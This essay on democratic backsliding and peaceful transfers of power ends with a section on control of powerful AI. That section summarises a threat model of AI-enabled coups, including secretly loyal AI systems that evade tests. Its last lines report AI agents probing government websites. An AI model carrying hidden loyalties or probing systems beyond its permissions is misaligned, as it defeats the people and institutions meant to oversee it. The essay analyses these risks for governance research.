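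In an earlier analysis published by Good Authority, Treisman modelled the risk of breakdown using income, economic growth, political history and the state of democracy in neighbouring countries. He put the American risk at up to 1 in 25 a year in the nineteenth century and below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Over a four-year term, the 2016 figure comes to as much as 1 in 750, which is up to 2,400 times Przeworski's estimate for an election. The estimates differ this much even though both scholars used similar evidence and found the risk small.

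Treisman also reports that the risk in Weimar Germany in 1932 was 78 times the American one, and the risk in Chile in 1972 was 203 times. That implies Germany had at most a 2.6% chance of losing its democracy the year before it did, and Chile less than 7%. These low estimates show how much of the danger in a particular year comes from events and people that such models omit, though an unlikely event doesn't prove a model wrong. Treisman advises treating the estimates with caution.

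Critics doubt that the protection is as strong as it looked. *Democratic Decline in the United States* compares Trump's first presidency with Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary. All three countries had reached incomes at which a democratic reversal once seemed very unlikely, and democracy had looked well entrenched in two of them. The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because the United States is far richer than any of the three and outright reversions are almost unknown in developed countries. *Global Challenges to Democracy* notes that scholars disagree about whether democracy is retreating or has merely stopped advancing.

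Much of this disagreement is about which outcome to predict. A democracy can survive by every test while its government becomes steadily harder to remove.

### Governments that avoid losing

*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) defines backsliding as a process in which the government takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove it by democratic means. A government that does this well is unlikely to lose an election, so it has no need to refuse to concede.

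Suppose a government has a 40% chance of losing the next election and would refuse to leave after one defeat in ten. Refusals should follow 4% of its elections. If it then redraws the districts, takes over the broadcasters and disqualifies its strongest opponent, cutting its chance of losing to 4%, refusals should follow only 0.4% of elections. Judged by the share of elections followed by a refusal, the country looks ten times safer, but the government is no more willing to leave and voters have lost most of their power to remove it.

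Przeworski's model of breakdowns would also fail to detect the change, since income and the number of past alternations stay the same when a government captures the election commission. His data come from a time when democracies usually ended on a particular day. Przeworski points out that historians can date the end of Weimar democracy to 23 March 1933 and of Chile's to 11 September 1973. In his 2026 interview with Gultasli, he said that Thailand's was the only democracy to have suffered a coup since about 2000, though others would add Mali in 2012. Meanwhile, elected governments have learned to entrench themselves while keeping the formal trappings of democracy.

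Luo and Przeworski find two conditions under which an incumbent weakens citizens' power to remove him. Citizens may like him so much that they knowingly let him do it, or they may oppose him so firmly that he can't stay in office otherwise. Venezuela arguably went through both, the first under the popular Hugo Chávez and the second under Nicolás Maduro. Democracy is safest when voters find the rival politicians neither very appealing nor very unappealing. Luo and Przeworski add that citizens must allow a more appealing incumbent some security in office to keep democracy safe, presumably because a leader who expects to win fairly has less to gain from cheating.

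Przeworski told Gultasli that people who protest against a government that has just won an election look undemocratic themselves. But if they wait until the threat is obvious, they may be too late.

If backsliding works, incumbents should win more often. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, by Little and Meng, found little evidence of this worldwide over the previous decade. Election results are a good test because they are harder to dispute than experts' ratings of democracy. But a worldwide average can hide a few serious cases. It can also hide the second of Luo and Przeworski's conditions. If incumbents become less popular and tilt the rules just enough to compensate, they will lose about as often as before, even though voters are removing fewer of the governments they want to remove.

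Tilting the rules often fails to prevent defeat. The political scientist Javier Corrales says in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Corrales* that elections under leaders who do this are often "incredibly rigged" but can still be competitive. Poland's governing party lost its majority in 2023 and left office, and Orbán conceded in 2026. Maduro's government had spent years weakening the opposition but still faced a heavy defeat in 2024, and it refused to leave. Backsliding makes a government less likely to face the choice between leaving and refusing, but it doesn't determine which the government will choose.

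Przeworski has found the United States especially hard to classify. In his diary for 11 February 2025, he wrote that nothing Trump had done so far disqualified the country as a democracy, because he had won a fair election and was carrying out his promises. But dozens of Trump's measures broke existing laws, and the government was pursuing some that courts had temporarily stopped. Przeworski could find no precedent for an election leading to so large a transformation, and said that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening. By 2026 he was telling Gultasli that democracy was "truly in danger" in the United States, though he saw no such threat in comparable rich countries and no general crisis.

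The Republicans' loss of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 shows that American voters could still defeat the governing party nationally. But the presidency was not on the ballot, so Trump kept it. The Constitution bars him from winning a third term, so if the Republicans lose the presidential election in November 2028, another Republican will have to decide whether to concede. Trump will still run the government until the following January.

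## What does a routine of surrender prove that a single abdication cannot?

If the Republicans lose the presidency in 2028, the candidate who has to concede may never have lost a national election before. A forecast of what that person will do can draw on evidence about their character or about the arrangement under which American presidents lose elections and leave office. A past departure can provide either kind of evidence, but seldom much of both.

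In a single abdication, one ruler leaves voluntarily at a time he or she chooses. George Washington's abdications are the most famous. In a routine surrender, successive rulers leave on a schedule and by a result they do not choose, as defeated American presidents have since 1801. People tend to admire the single abdication more, and it is better evidence about the ruler who leaves, but it is much worse evidence about that ruler's successors.

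### When an act reveals character

Economists have a precise account of when a visible act is evidence of a hidden quality. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. A given amount of education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort and money, and it does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to applicants with enough education and 1 to the rest.

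Suppose "enough" education costs less productive workers 1.5 and more productive workers 0.75. Less productive workers who got it would have only 0.5 left from the higher wage, so they do better without it. More productive workers would have 1.25 left, so they get it, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If the required amount is so small that it costs them only 0.5 and 0.25, everyone gets it and the employer learns nothing. The signal works only if it costs less productive workers more and the employer requires enough of it. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, states the general condition that a signal must be less costly for some types of sender than for others.

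Giving up power can work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power is worth 10 to an ambitious general and 2 to one who would rather be farming, and that either would gain public honour worth 5 by resigning. Only the would-be farmer resigns, so the public can tell the two apart. But if an attempt to keep power would succeed only one time in ten, trying is worth about 1 to the ambitious general, so he resigns too and the public can't distinguish them. Both would also resign if the honour were worth 12, even if they could keep power.

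Rulers are harder to judge than workers in one respect. The employer in Spence's model eventually learns how productive each recruit is and can correct mistaken beliefs about education, but when a ruler retires for good, nobody learns what he would have done with more power. Washington is unusual because he later returned to power.

### Washington's two resignations

On 23 December 1783, after Britain had recognised American independence, Washington resigned his commission as commander-in-chief before Congress in Annapolis. In his *Resignation Address* he also took leave of "all the employments of public life".

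Congress could not have forced Washington to give up power. American Heritage reports that unpaid soldiers had surrounded Congress's hall earlier that year. Congress moved to Princeton and then to Annapolis, where only eighteen members turned up, representing seven of the thirteen states. An article on History News Network says that Washington could have dispersed Congress and enriched himself and his officers. The historian Gordon Wood writes in VQR that many people thought he could have become king or dictator. Earlier victorious generals, such as Oliver Cromwell, had expected political rewards to match their victories.

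These claims give Washington's resignation in December somewhat too much credit. Most of his soldiers had gone home by then, so he had less power to give up than in March, when angry officers at Newburgh were discussing how to defy Congress and he talked them out of it. He probably gave up more by showing restraint in March than by resigning in December. Congress also judged him on his conduct over eight years, replying to his resignation that he had respected "the rights of the civil power" throughout the war.

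Washington also gained a great deal by resigning. Wood calls the resignation the greatest act of Washington's life and the one that made him famous, and says Washington knew very well what effect it would have. Admirers compared him to Cincinnatus, the Roman who took nearly unlimited power in wartime, won quickly and went back to his farm. George III is supposed to have praised him too, though McDonald's *Cincinnatus Reborn* traces the remark to a later report by the painter Benjamin West.

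A man who cared mainly about fame might therefore have resigned just as Washington did. This makes the resignation weaker evidence of modesty, but not weaker evidence that he could be trusted with an army, since a general who cared mainly about power would have stayed. His concern for his reputation also gave other people influence over him. Wood reports that when Virginia offered Washington 150 shares in two canal companies, he wrote to one friend after another to ask how accepting them would look, and eventually gave the shares to a college.

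Washington did not keep his promise to stay out of public life. In 1787 he agonised over whether attending the Constitutional Convention would break it. According to Wood, he finally went because staying away might have looked like hoping for the government to collapse so that he could seize power with the army. Hillman, in *Resignation of Military Commission*, notes the irony that resigning had raised his standing so much that he could not stay retired. The delegates unanimously chose him to preside, and the electors then unanimously chose him as president. Washington can hardly have planned this when he resigned in 1783, because the presidency did not yet exist, but a patient and ambitious man might have resigned in the hope of exactly this outcome.

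In March 1797 Washington left office again, after two terms as president. No law limited how long a president could serve, and he could probably have won a third term. Wood regards his leaving as the most important thing he did as president. It was less of a sacrifice than it looks, since he was 65, tired, and sick of what Republican newspapers printed about him. Even so, Americans had trusted him with power a second time partly because he gave it up the first time, and his leaving again let them check that judgment, as Spence's employer can but observers of an abdication usually cannot.

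Washington's two resignations are strong evidence that he was willing to give up power, but very weak evidence that his successor, John Adams, would be, because a president does not inherit his predecessor's character. The Roman general Sulla gave up his dictatorship in about 79 BC, but 35 years later Julius Caesar held the same office for life.

A great man's example can influence his successors. Wood says that Washington "made rule by more ordinary mortals possible", and no later president served more than two terms until Franklin Roosevelt, who won a third in 1940. But that custom concerned how often a president should run. Washington never lost a presidential election, so he never had to decide whether to accept defeat. He left because he wanted to, so nobody found out whether the country could have removed him against his will.

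### Good and bad losers

Unlike a single abdication, a routine surrender is weak evidence of the loser's character. Suppose half of all losing presidents are scrupulous and always leave, while the other half would stay if they could. Under a strong arrangement, 96% of the unscrupulous ones leave too, because the police, courts and officials will not help them stay. Overall, 98% of losers leave, so seeing one leave raises the chance that he is scrupulous only from 50% to 51%.

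Without the arrangement, all the unscrupulous losers stay in office and only half of all losers leave. Leaving then proves a loser's good character, but nobody can rely on the next loser to leave.

The better the arrangement works, the less people can learn about a president from his departure. Admirers of a gracious loser often praise his character, and he may deserve it, but an unscrupulous president in the same position would usually have left office on the same day. Observers do learn about the arrangement, because departures are nearly twice as common with it as without it.

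### Presuming every ruler a knave

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason for caring more about the arrangement. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he repeated political writers' maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is a knave who acts only from private interest. The constitution should then use that interest to make him serve the public. Otherwise, people have no security except the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume considered no security at all.

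Hume thought it strange that the maxim that every man should be supposed a knave could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and he explained this by the way people behave in groups. Honour restrains a party much less than an individual, because a man who does something dishonest for his party can count on its approval and soon stops caring what its opponents think. In an assembly the majority decides, so a self-interested majority makes the whole body act as if nobody in it cared about the public. Hume was writing about Parliament, but his explanation fits a beaten party at least as well as a beaten president. Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim directly from this essay, according to the National Constitution Center.

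James Madison (1788) applied the same reasoning to the American constitution in *The Federalist 51*, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but its editors think the internal evidence points to Madison.) He argued that officials in each branch of government should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that rival interests make up for "the defect of better motives". He called dependence on the people the primary control on government, and the separation of powers an auxiliary precaution.

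Madison does not discuss a president who loses an election and stays, but his essay contains a good argument against relying on rulers like Washington. He says one way to protect a minority is to set up an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king. He considered this "a precarious security" because such a ruler might side with an oppressive majority or turn against everyone. A country that depends on its ruler's willingness to retire has a similar problem, since the next ruler may not be willing.

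The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Przeworski followed in his defence of elections, made this the central problem of political theory. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), Popper complained that thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule, when he wanted to ask how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He objected even to a benevolent dictator, who would deprive everyone else of responsibility. A year earlier, in Der Spiegel's *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), he had said that it does not matter who rules if the government can be removed without bloodshed. This is an exaggeration, since a bad government can do a lot of damage in four years. But he added that a government has a strong incentive to please people who can throw it out. If voters can remove a government, both its good conduct and its departure are therefore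 weak evidence of good character.

On Popper's question, Washington's resignations are almost no help. To answer it, one has to look at rulers whom other people wanted to remove.

### How fast the evidence adds up

The two kinds of world described above can serve as rival hypotheses about a country. Under hypothesis A, the arrangement works and any loser leaves office with probability 0.98. Under hypothesis B, leaving depends on the loser's character and has probability 0.5. Suppose an observer initially thinks A and B are equally likely.

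Each departure multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.98 / 0.5, or 1.96. A refusal in which the loser keeps office has a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.5 under B, so it divides the odds by 25.

| Departures so far | Odds in favour of A | Odds after one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 25 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 13 |
| 5 | 29 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 837 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| 22 | 2.7 million to 1 | 108,000 to 1 |

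One refusal offsets the evidence from nearly five departures. It therefore puts an observer almost back where he began in a country that has had only five, but barely matters in one that has had 22, as the United States had by 2020.

The last row is hard to believe. An observer who saw an American president lose and successfully stay in office would not, and should not, remain more than 99.99% sure that the arrangement worked. The calculation goes wrong partly because it allows only two possibilities. If the alternative to A is that losers leave 90% of the time, 22 departures favour A by only about 6.5 to 1, and one refusal reduces that to 1.3 to 1. The record convincingly rules out a coin toss but does little to distinguish a country where one loser in fifty would stay from one where one in ten would.

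The other problem is that multiplying by 1.96 each time treats the departures as independent. Eight of the 22 American defeats fell in two twelve-year stretches, 1840–52 and 1884–96, when the presidency kept passing between the same two parties. Grover Cleveland and Benjamin Harrison each beat the other once. Cleveland, who left office in 1889 and came back in 1893, was not an independent test the second time. If the 22 departures were worth only five independent ones, the odds would be 29 to 1 again, and one refusal would erase nearly all of that advantage.

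A loser may also refuse and still have to leave, as Donald Trump did in 2020–21. Counting that case only as a refusal leaves out the most useful fact, that he tried to stay and could not. Under hypothesis B an unscrupulous loser stays, so his failure is very hard to explain without some sort of arrangement. It is better evidence for one than a willing departure, which fits either hypothesis. The case is less reassuring if the attempt nearly succeeded, since the next one may succeed.

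### From 1 in 24 to 1 in 1.8 million

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through a similar problem in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an urn containing two balls, each either black or white. Somebody draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws a white ball again. Two white draws would happen one time in four if one ball were black, and every time if both were white. The odds are therefore four to one that both are white, and the chance of drawing white a third time is 9 in 10.

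His urn differs from the example of the losing presidents in that a single black ball would refute the hypothesis that both balls are white, however many white draws came before it. Hypothesis A survives a refusal only because it allows for one in fifty. People who say that a country's presidents always leave when they lose are making a claim like the one that both balls are white, so one exception should change their minds completely.

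Laplace then dropped the two fixed hypotheses and supposed that the chance of success could be anything from zero to one, with every value equally likely at first. He averaged over these values, giving more weight to those that fit the record better, and found that after *n* successes in a row the chance of another is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Statisticians call this the rule of succession. Under this rule, after 22 departures in 22 defeats, the chance that the next loser leaves is 23/24, and the chance that the loser does not leave is 1 in 24, or about 4%.

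If the events of 2020–21 count as a failure, the rule gives a 2 in 25 chance of another. If they count as a departure, because Trump had left office by noon on 20 January, the chance of a failure is 1 in 25.

Przeworski's model gave 1 in 1.8 million for roughly the same record. Coincidentally, Laplace got almost the same number when he calculated the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. He reckoned that history went back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and since the sun had risen on every one of them, he put the odds at 1,826,214 to one. Reaching such odds by counting alone would take about 18 million years in which the defeated party always left office, at the American rate of about one defeat of the president's party a decade.

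Laplace explained why someone might reasonably be far more confident than the count allows. The odds on the sunrise are "incomparably greater", he wrote, for a person who understands what makes the sun rise and can see that nothing is about to stop it. This is the best defence of Przeworski's number, because Przeworski's model used income and other countries' records, which Laplace's rule leaves out. The rule also assumes that, before anyone has lost an election, a loser is as likely to stay as to leave. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very high and very low chances, lowers the estimate from 1 in 24 to 1 in 46. Both figures are probably too high for a rich, old democracy.

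But political scientists do not understand handovers as well as astronomers understand the solar system. Przeworski's estimate also resembles another rule, which Laplace rejected. The naturalist Buffon had supposed that the chance of failure halves with every success, and Laplace remarked that Buffon did not know the true method. After 22 successes, Buffon's rule gives about 1 in 4.2 million. Przeworski used a regression instead, but he too could reach such a small number only by letting the risk fall very steeply with each alternation.

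Most of the 75,000-fold gap between the two estimates comes from how much each method assumes before the 22 cases are counted. The estimates also cover different events, though this could not explain so large a gap. Laplace's rule here predicts whether one defeated president will leave office, while Przeworski's data are about constitutional breakdowns.

### What the departures could not test

Suppose that, under hypothesis C, losers leave office 98% of the time in ordinary conditions but only half the time when defeat could mean prison, ruin or permanent exclusion from power. Przeworski's theory implies something like this, because under it losers comply only if defeat is neither too damaging nor permanent.

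If all 22 defeats happened in ordinary conditions, A and C predicted them equally well, so the record gives no reason to prefer either, and nor would a record of 200. A single successful refusal under strain would then favour C by 25 to 1. Two of the handovers, in 1801 and 1861, arguably did take place under strain, though including 1861 is generous given the secessions that winter. If both are included, the other twenty still don't affect the comparison. A starts ahead by 3.8 to 1, but one successful refusal under strain would still put C ahead by 6.5 to 1.

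Przeworski's diary for February 2025 shows how easily a record of peaceful elections can mislead. He writes that elections fail to keep the peace when they produce revolutionary transformations, and that, "as the absence of precedents indicates", they never produce such transformations unless a government uses force. He wrote this while watching what he considered an unprecedented transformation. Earlier elections could not have shown how losers behave after such a change, because by his own account there had never been one.

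Conditions also last a long time and then change for everyone at once. In a country that stays rich and keeps its army out of politics for eighty years, a dozen losers may leave office for the same few reasons. If those reasons disappear, all the evidence from those eighty years becomes less relevant.

Rulers can also avoid the test. Suppose B is true and five out of ten rulers would refuse to leave after a defeat. If those five cancel or rig the elections they expect to lose, the record contains only the other five, who lost and left. An observer who counts departures will favour A by 29 to 1, although A is false. The mistake is easy to make because nothing in the record looks wrong. Where the ruling party never loses, as in Botswana until 2024, the observer at least knows that no ruler has faced the test.

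These limits apply less to a country where very different losers have left office after close, bitter elections as well as landslides. Ten such departures would be stronger evidence than thirty easy ones. A record of departures would be more useful if it also noted what each loser stood to lose and whether he could have stayed.

### Does character still carry the routine?

A critic could say that this gives the arrangement too much credit. Removing a president depends on people following the constitution, and they need a reason to follow it when their own side tells them not to. If they lost their scruples, the same laws and electoral calendar might accomplish nothing.

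There is a good deal of truth in this, and some of the evidence comes from Hume. Later in the same essay, he asks why the House of Commons did not take over the whole British government, since it controlled the money and nobody could stop it. He answers that this would have gone against the interests of most members, because the Crown had offices to give them. But he says the Crown could rely on these offices only "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". His own example of a constitution that works by private interest therefore depends on some members being honest.

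A related objection to Popper's account is that a leader who leaves peacefully may hand power to someone who will not. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* says his definition avoids many pointless disputes but is unhelpful when the people who lose power believe in democracy and their successors do not. Popper never promised that democracy would prevent this. The United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* quotes his view that democratic institutions are not "faultless or foolproof", though he still advised free people to honour institutions above individuals.

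The critic is right that a routine needs character, but it needs much less of it in any one person. Suppose an unscrupulous loser can stay only if three officials all help him, and each independently has a two-in-three chance of refusing. He then succeeds one time in 27, so he leaves about 96% of the time, the figure hypothesis A assumed. If he needed only one such official, he would leave only 67% of the time. Dividing power among several people, as Madison recommended, lets the routine depend on fairly ordinary honesty rather than the character of a Washington. Each official only has to refuse to sign something false or to obey an illegal order.

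If the share who would refuse falls from two in three to one in three, the loser leaves only about 70% of the time, even though no law has changed and the record of past departures is just as long. The example also assumes that the officials decide independently. If the president has picked all three for their loyalty, they are more like one official than three. The party behavior Hume described makes this worse, since each official can expect his own side to approve.

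The critic's point therefore means that observers should watch who holds the relevant offices. Twenty-two departures are evidence that enough people in the right offices refused to help a loser, or that losers expected them to refuse, but this evidence concerns only the people in office at the time. In February 2025 Przeworski wrote that one immediate aim of Trump's administration was to make loyalty the only criterion for public service. If it succeeds, a count of past handovers will not reflect the change until someone loses an election.

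## What would an equivalent require of those who control powerful AI?

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers, police officers and officials to help, and each of them can refuse. AI systems may come to do much of their work. Elected leaders would control some of these systems, and the heads of the few companies that build the strongest ones would control others. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, so for them an equivalent of electoral defeat would have to come from something other than a vote.

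### How AI could change the loser's choice

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need human support. Developers could also give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests miss, or keep for themselves systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. The argument is a forecast about future systems, because it assumes AI that is more capable than people at a wide range of work.

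In Przeworski's terms, powerful AI would raise an election loser's chance of winning a fight. He had already acknowledged that votes are a poor guide to who would win once war becomes technical, and AI could make it much more technical.

In the earlier worked example, all terms of government together are worth 5, complying with a defeat is worth 2.26, and fighting reduces the losing party's payoff by 0.5. With even odds of winning a fight, refusing to comply is worth 2.0, so the party leaves office. If AI raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, refusing is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.5, or 3.5, and the party stays. To deter it, the reduction from fighting would have to exceed about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the original 0.5. A more generous winner could hardly help, because the reduction would still have to exceed 1.5 even if the winner took only half of the total value.

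The 0.8 is an invented number. The chance depends on how the loser's AI compares with everyone else's, and it might stay at 0.5 if the winner, the courts and the army all had equally good systems.

The example also leaves out the risk of a later coup. Suppose that before each new term there is a one-in-four chance that somebody overthrows the usurper, who gets nothing from then on. Winning a fight is then worth 2.5 instead of 5.

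| Value of refusing (complying is worth 2.26) | 25% risk of overthrow before each new term | No risk of overthrow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning a fight | 0.75: complies | 2.0: complies |
| 80% chance of winning a fight | 1.5: complies | 3.5: refuses |

Better odds of winning a fight for power and security against a later coup would together change the loser's decision to concede, though neither would alone. AI systems that never mutiny could provide both. With an 80% chance of winning, the loser refuses to concede once the risk of overthrow falls below about 11% a term. But a usurper who relied on AI this way would be betting that it really was loyal to him, and he would have few people left to check it.

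In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower change that needs no coup. They argue that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this dependence will weaken as AI replaces them. In the worked example, weaker dependence would reduce the harm a loser suffers by refusing to concede, since a strike hurts a usurper only if he needs the strikers. If that harm falls from 0.5 to 0.2, refusing is worth 2.3 even with a 50% chance of success, so the loser stays in power without having become any stronger.

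*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may be wrong, because a process that damaged the economy and the state might also damage the AI industry. This matters more for predictions about the fate of humanity than for compliance with elections, because a government could come to depend much less on its citizens even if AI progress eventually stopped.

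AI could also make compliance easier. It could help independent monitors check a vote count. If it made a country much richer, losing office might hurt less, as Przeworski thinks it already does in rich countries. Nobody knows whether these effects would be larger than the ones that make compliance harder.

### What a handover would need

No one has studied a series of handovers of powerful AI, because there hasn't been one. The requirements that follow are inferences from elections, and some may apply poorly to AI.

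An American president's term ends on a date he cannot move, and voters he did not choose decide whether he gets another. Someone in charge of a powerful AI system would likewise need a term that ended unless a body outside his control renewed it. A rule that he must step down if the system becomes too dangerous would be much weaker, because he or people he had hired would usually decide when that had happened. Choosing the outside body is difficult because shareholders, a regulator and a legislature would each judge him by different standards, and the electoral record doesn't show which of them would judge AI well.

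The result must be clear even to people who dislike it. An election produces a number, but a safety evaluation is a long document that experts can interpret differently. The deciding body could consider such evaluations, but it would have to publish a short answer on whether the holder's authority continues. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the published answer was the body's actual decision, as independent monitors confirmed the count in Serbia.

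The successor has to be able to take over the AI system. This requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), the computing power to run it, and the passwords and cryptographic keys that control both. It also requires cancelling the old holder's access. A dismissed executive might keep a copy of the model, which a defeated president cannot do with an army. Running that copy on a large scale would still take a great many chips, and a large data centre is easier to find than a copied file.

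Someone also has to know how to run the system, so a successor would need the kind of help that two of Adams's department heads offered Jefferson. Without it, the successor can do little except switch the system off. If many people depend on the system, switching it off will look very disruptive, and the old holder can present himself as indispensable. Preparing a successor in advance would help, but each additional person with access gives a thief or a foreign government another person to steal it from.

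Subordinates, some of which may be AI systems, must stop obeying anyone whose authority has expired. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines the idea. Developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even those that served the people they worked for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which requires human agents to obey the law whatever their instructions. A law-following system in the White House would stop taking orders from an outgoing president at noon on 20 January and start taking them from the lawful successor.

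An AI system that obeys only the lawful president could be a great improvement on officials who are frightened or loyal to a party. But it has to identify the president correctly, and the defeated one may control the information it receives. If he can still retrain it, he can make it obey him anyway, so control over retraining must be transferred too. Laws can also change. Jammeh's parliament extended his term two days before it was due to end, and a system that followed Gambian law might have treated the extension as valid.

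Replacing several officials with copies of one AI system would also reduce the number of independent decisions. In the earlier example, an unscrupulous loser who needed three independent officials succeeded one time in 27. Three copies of one model will probably all refuse or all agree, so if the model is as likely to refuse as each official was, two times in three, he succeeds one time in three. A model that refused 99 times in 100 would be safer than the three officials, but a single flaw, or one person with permission to alter it, would put the whole arrangement at risk. Davidson and his co-authors recommended that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of the independence.

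The loser needs safety and some chance of returning to power. For an executive, that might mean keeping his savings, facing no prosecution for honest mistakes, and being eligible for the same post later. AI makes the chance of return harder to promise. If the next holder could use one term to gain a permanent lead, the loser would have no later contest to wait for. In the worked example, a winner who takes 70% and can never lose again leaves the loser with 1.5, and a party would fight even if its odds of winning were no better than even. Terms would therefore have to be much shorter than the time it takes to build such a lead, and four years may be too long.

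The people involved would also need practice. Handovers of less powerful systems could reveal lost credentials, missing instructions and staff who will work for only one boss. They would reveal much less about how the person in control behaves when he has a great deal to lose.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came closest to testing such an arrangement. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered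 them jobs.

Unlike Jammeh, who refused to leave, Altman lost his post at once and negotiated his return while other people ran the company. But although the board had the legal power to remove him, it could not make the removal last.

The dismissal met very few of the requirements. It came without warning, so nobody could prepare, and the board went through two interim chief executives in three days. Employees could not check the board's brief explanation. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

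Altman was quite safe because he had a job offer from Microsoft. Safety usually makes it easier for a loser to leave, but it also gave Altman a strong bargaining position because his staff could go with him. A defeated president doesn't have this leverage, since the civil service stays with the government.

The case is evidence that a board's legal power to remove an executive is worth little if employees will not accept its use. It is much weaker evidence about whether a board could remove an executive whose AI had become dangerous, because the review found that safety was not the issue, and the employees may have been right to think the board had made a mistake.

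Employees had this influence because OpenAI was worth little without them. If AI did most of their work, a mass resignation would matter less, and the outcome would depend more on who held the credentials. The board could enforce a dismissal if it held them, but an executive who held them could ignore both the board and the staff.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, according to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone he designates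 decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The committee's veto gives real power to people other than the chief executive, which OpenAI's arrangements in 2023 did less clearly. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial one without a vote. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company named the heads of Nubank and BNY to its boards while it considered a stock market listing in 2027.

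A veto over one model release takes much less from a chief executive than an electoral defeat takes from an incumbent. The executive keeps his job, the model and the staff, and can try again with the next model. He will probably comply for that reason, so his compliance would be poor evidence that he would give up the company.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, and can generally remove, a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

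The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to act through its directors. It may not fully control a majority of the board. Stokel-Walker says it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a reposted news story, says the trust elects only three by itself and nominates a fourth, who cannot be appointed or removed without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, is on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the Head Topics account is right, the trust can count on only three votes to remove a founder and needs a fourth from a director the founders could have blocked.

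*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the company's earlier arrangement, just before it filed for the listing. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. It is unclear whether he could have broken a tie over his own dismissal, and a rule for removing someone should settle that.

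The trustees serve one-year terms, somewhat like an electoral calendar, but they elect their own successors, and the trust agreement is not public. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Hume warned against that kind of gamble in his maxim about knaves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that they will largely run the company until enough of them have left. Under Anthropic's plan, once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Directors' terms would then end on fixed dates they did not choose, which is closer to an electoral calendar than anything the company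 has now. But the schedule starts only after the founders leave, and they have a great deal of influence over when they go, so their departure would be more like Washington's retirement than Adams's exit after losing an election.

Anthropic designed the structure largely to stop investors from forcing it to put profit ahead of its mission, and the structure may do that well. But an arrangement that protects the founders from being removed by investors also protects them from other people who might have better reasons to remove them.

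### Pauses and the White House accord

AI companies have sometimes held back voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September the company paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

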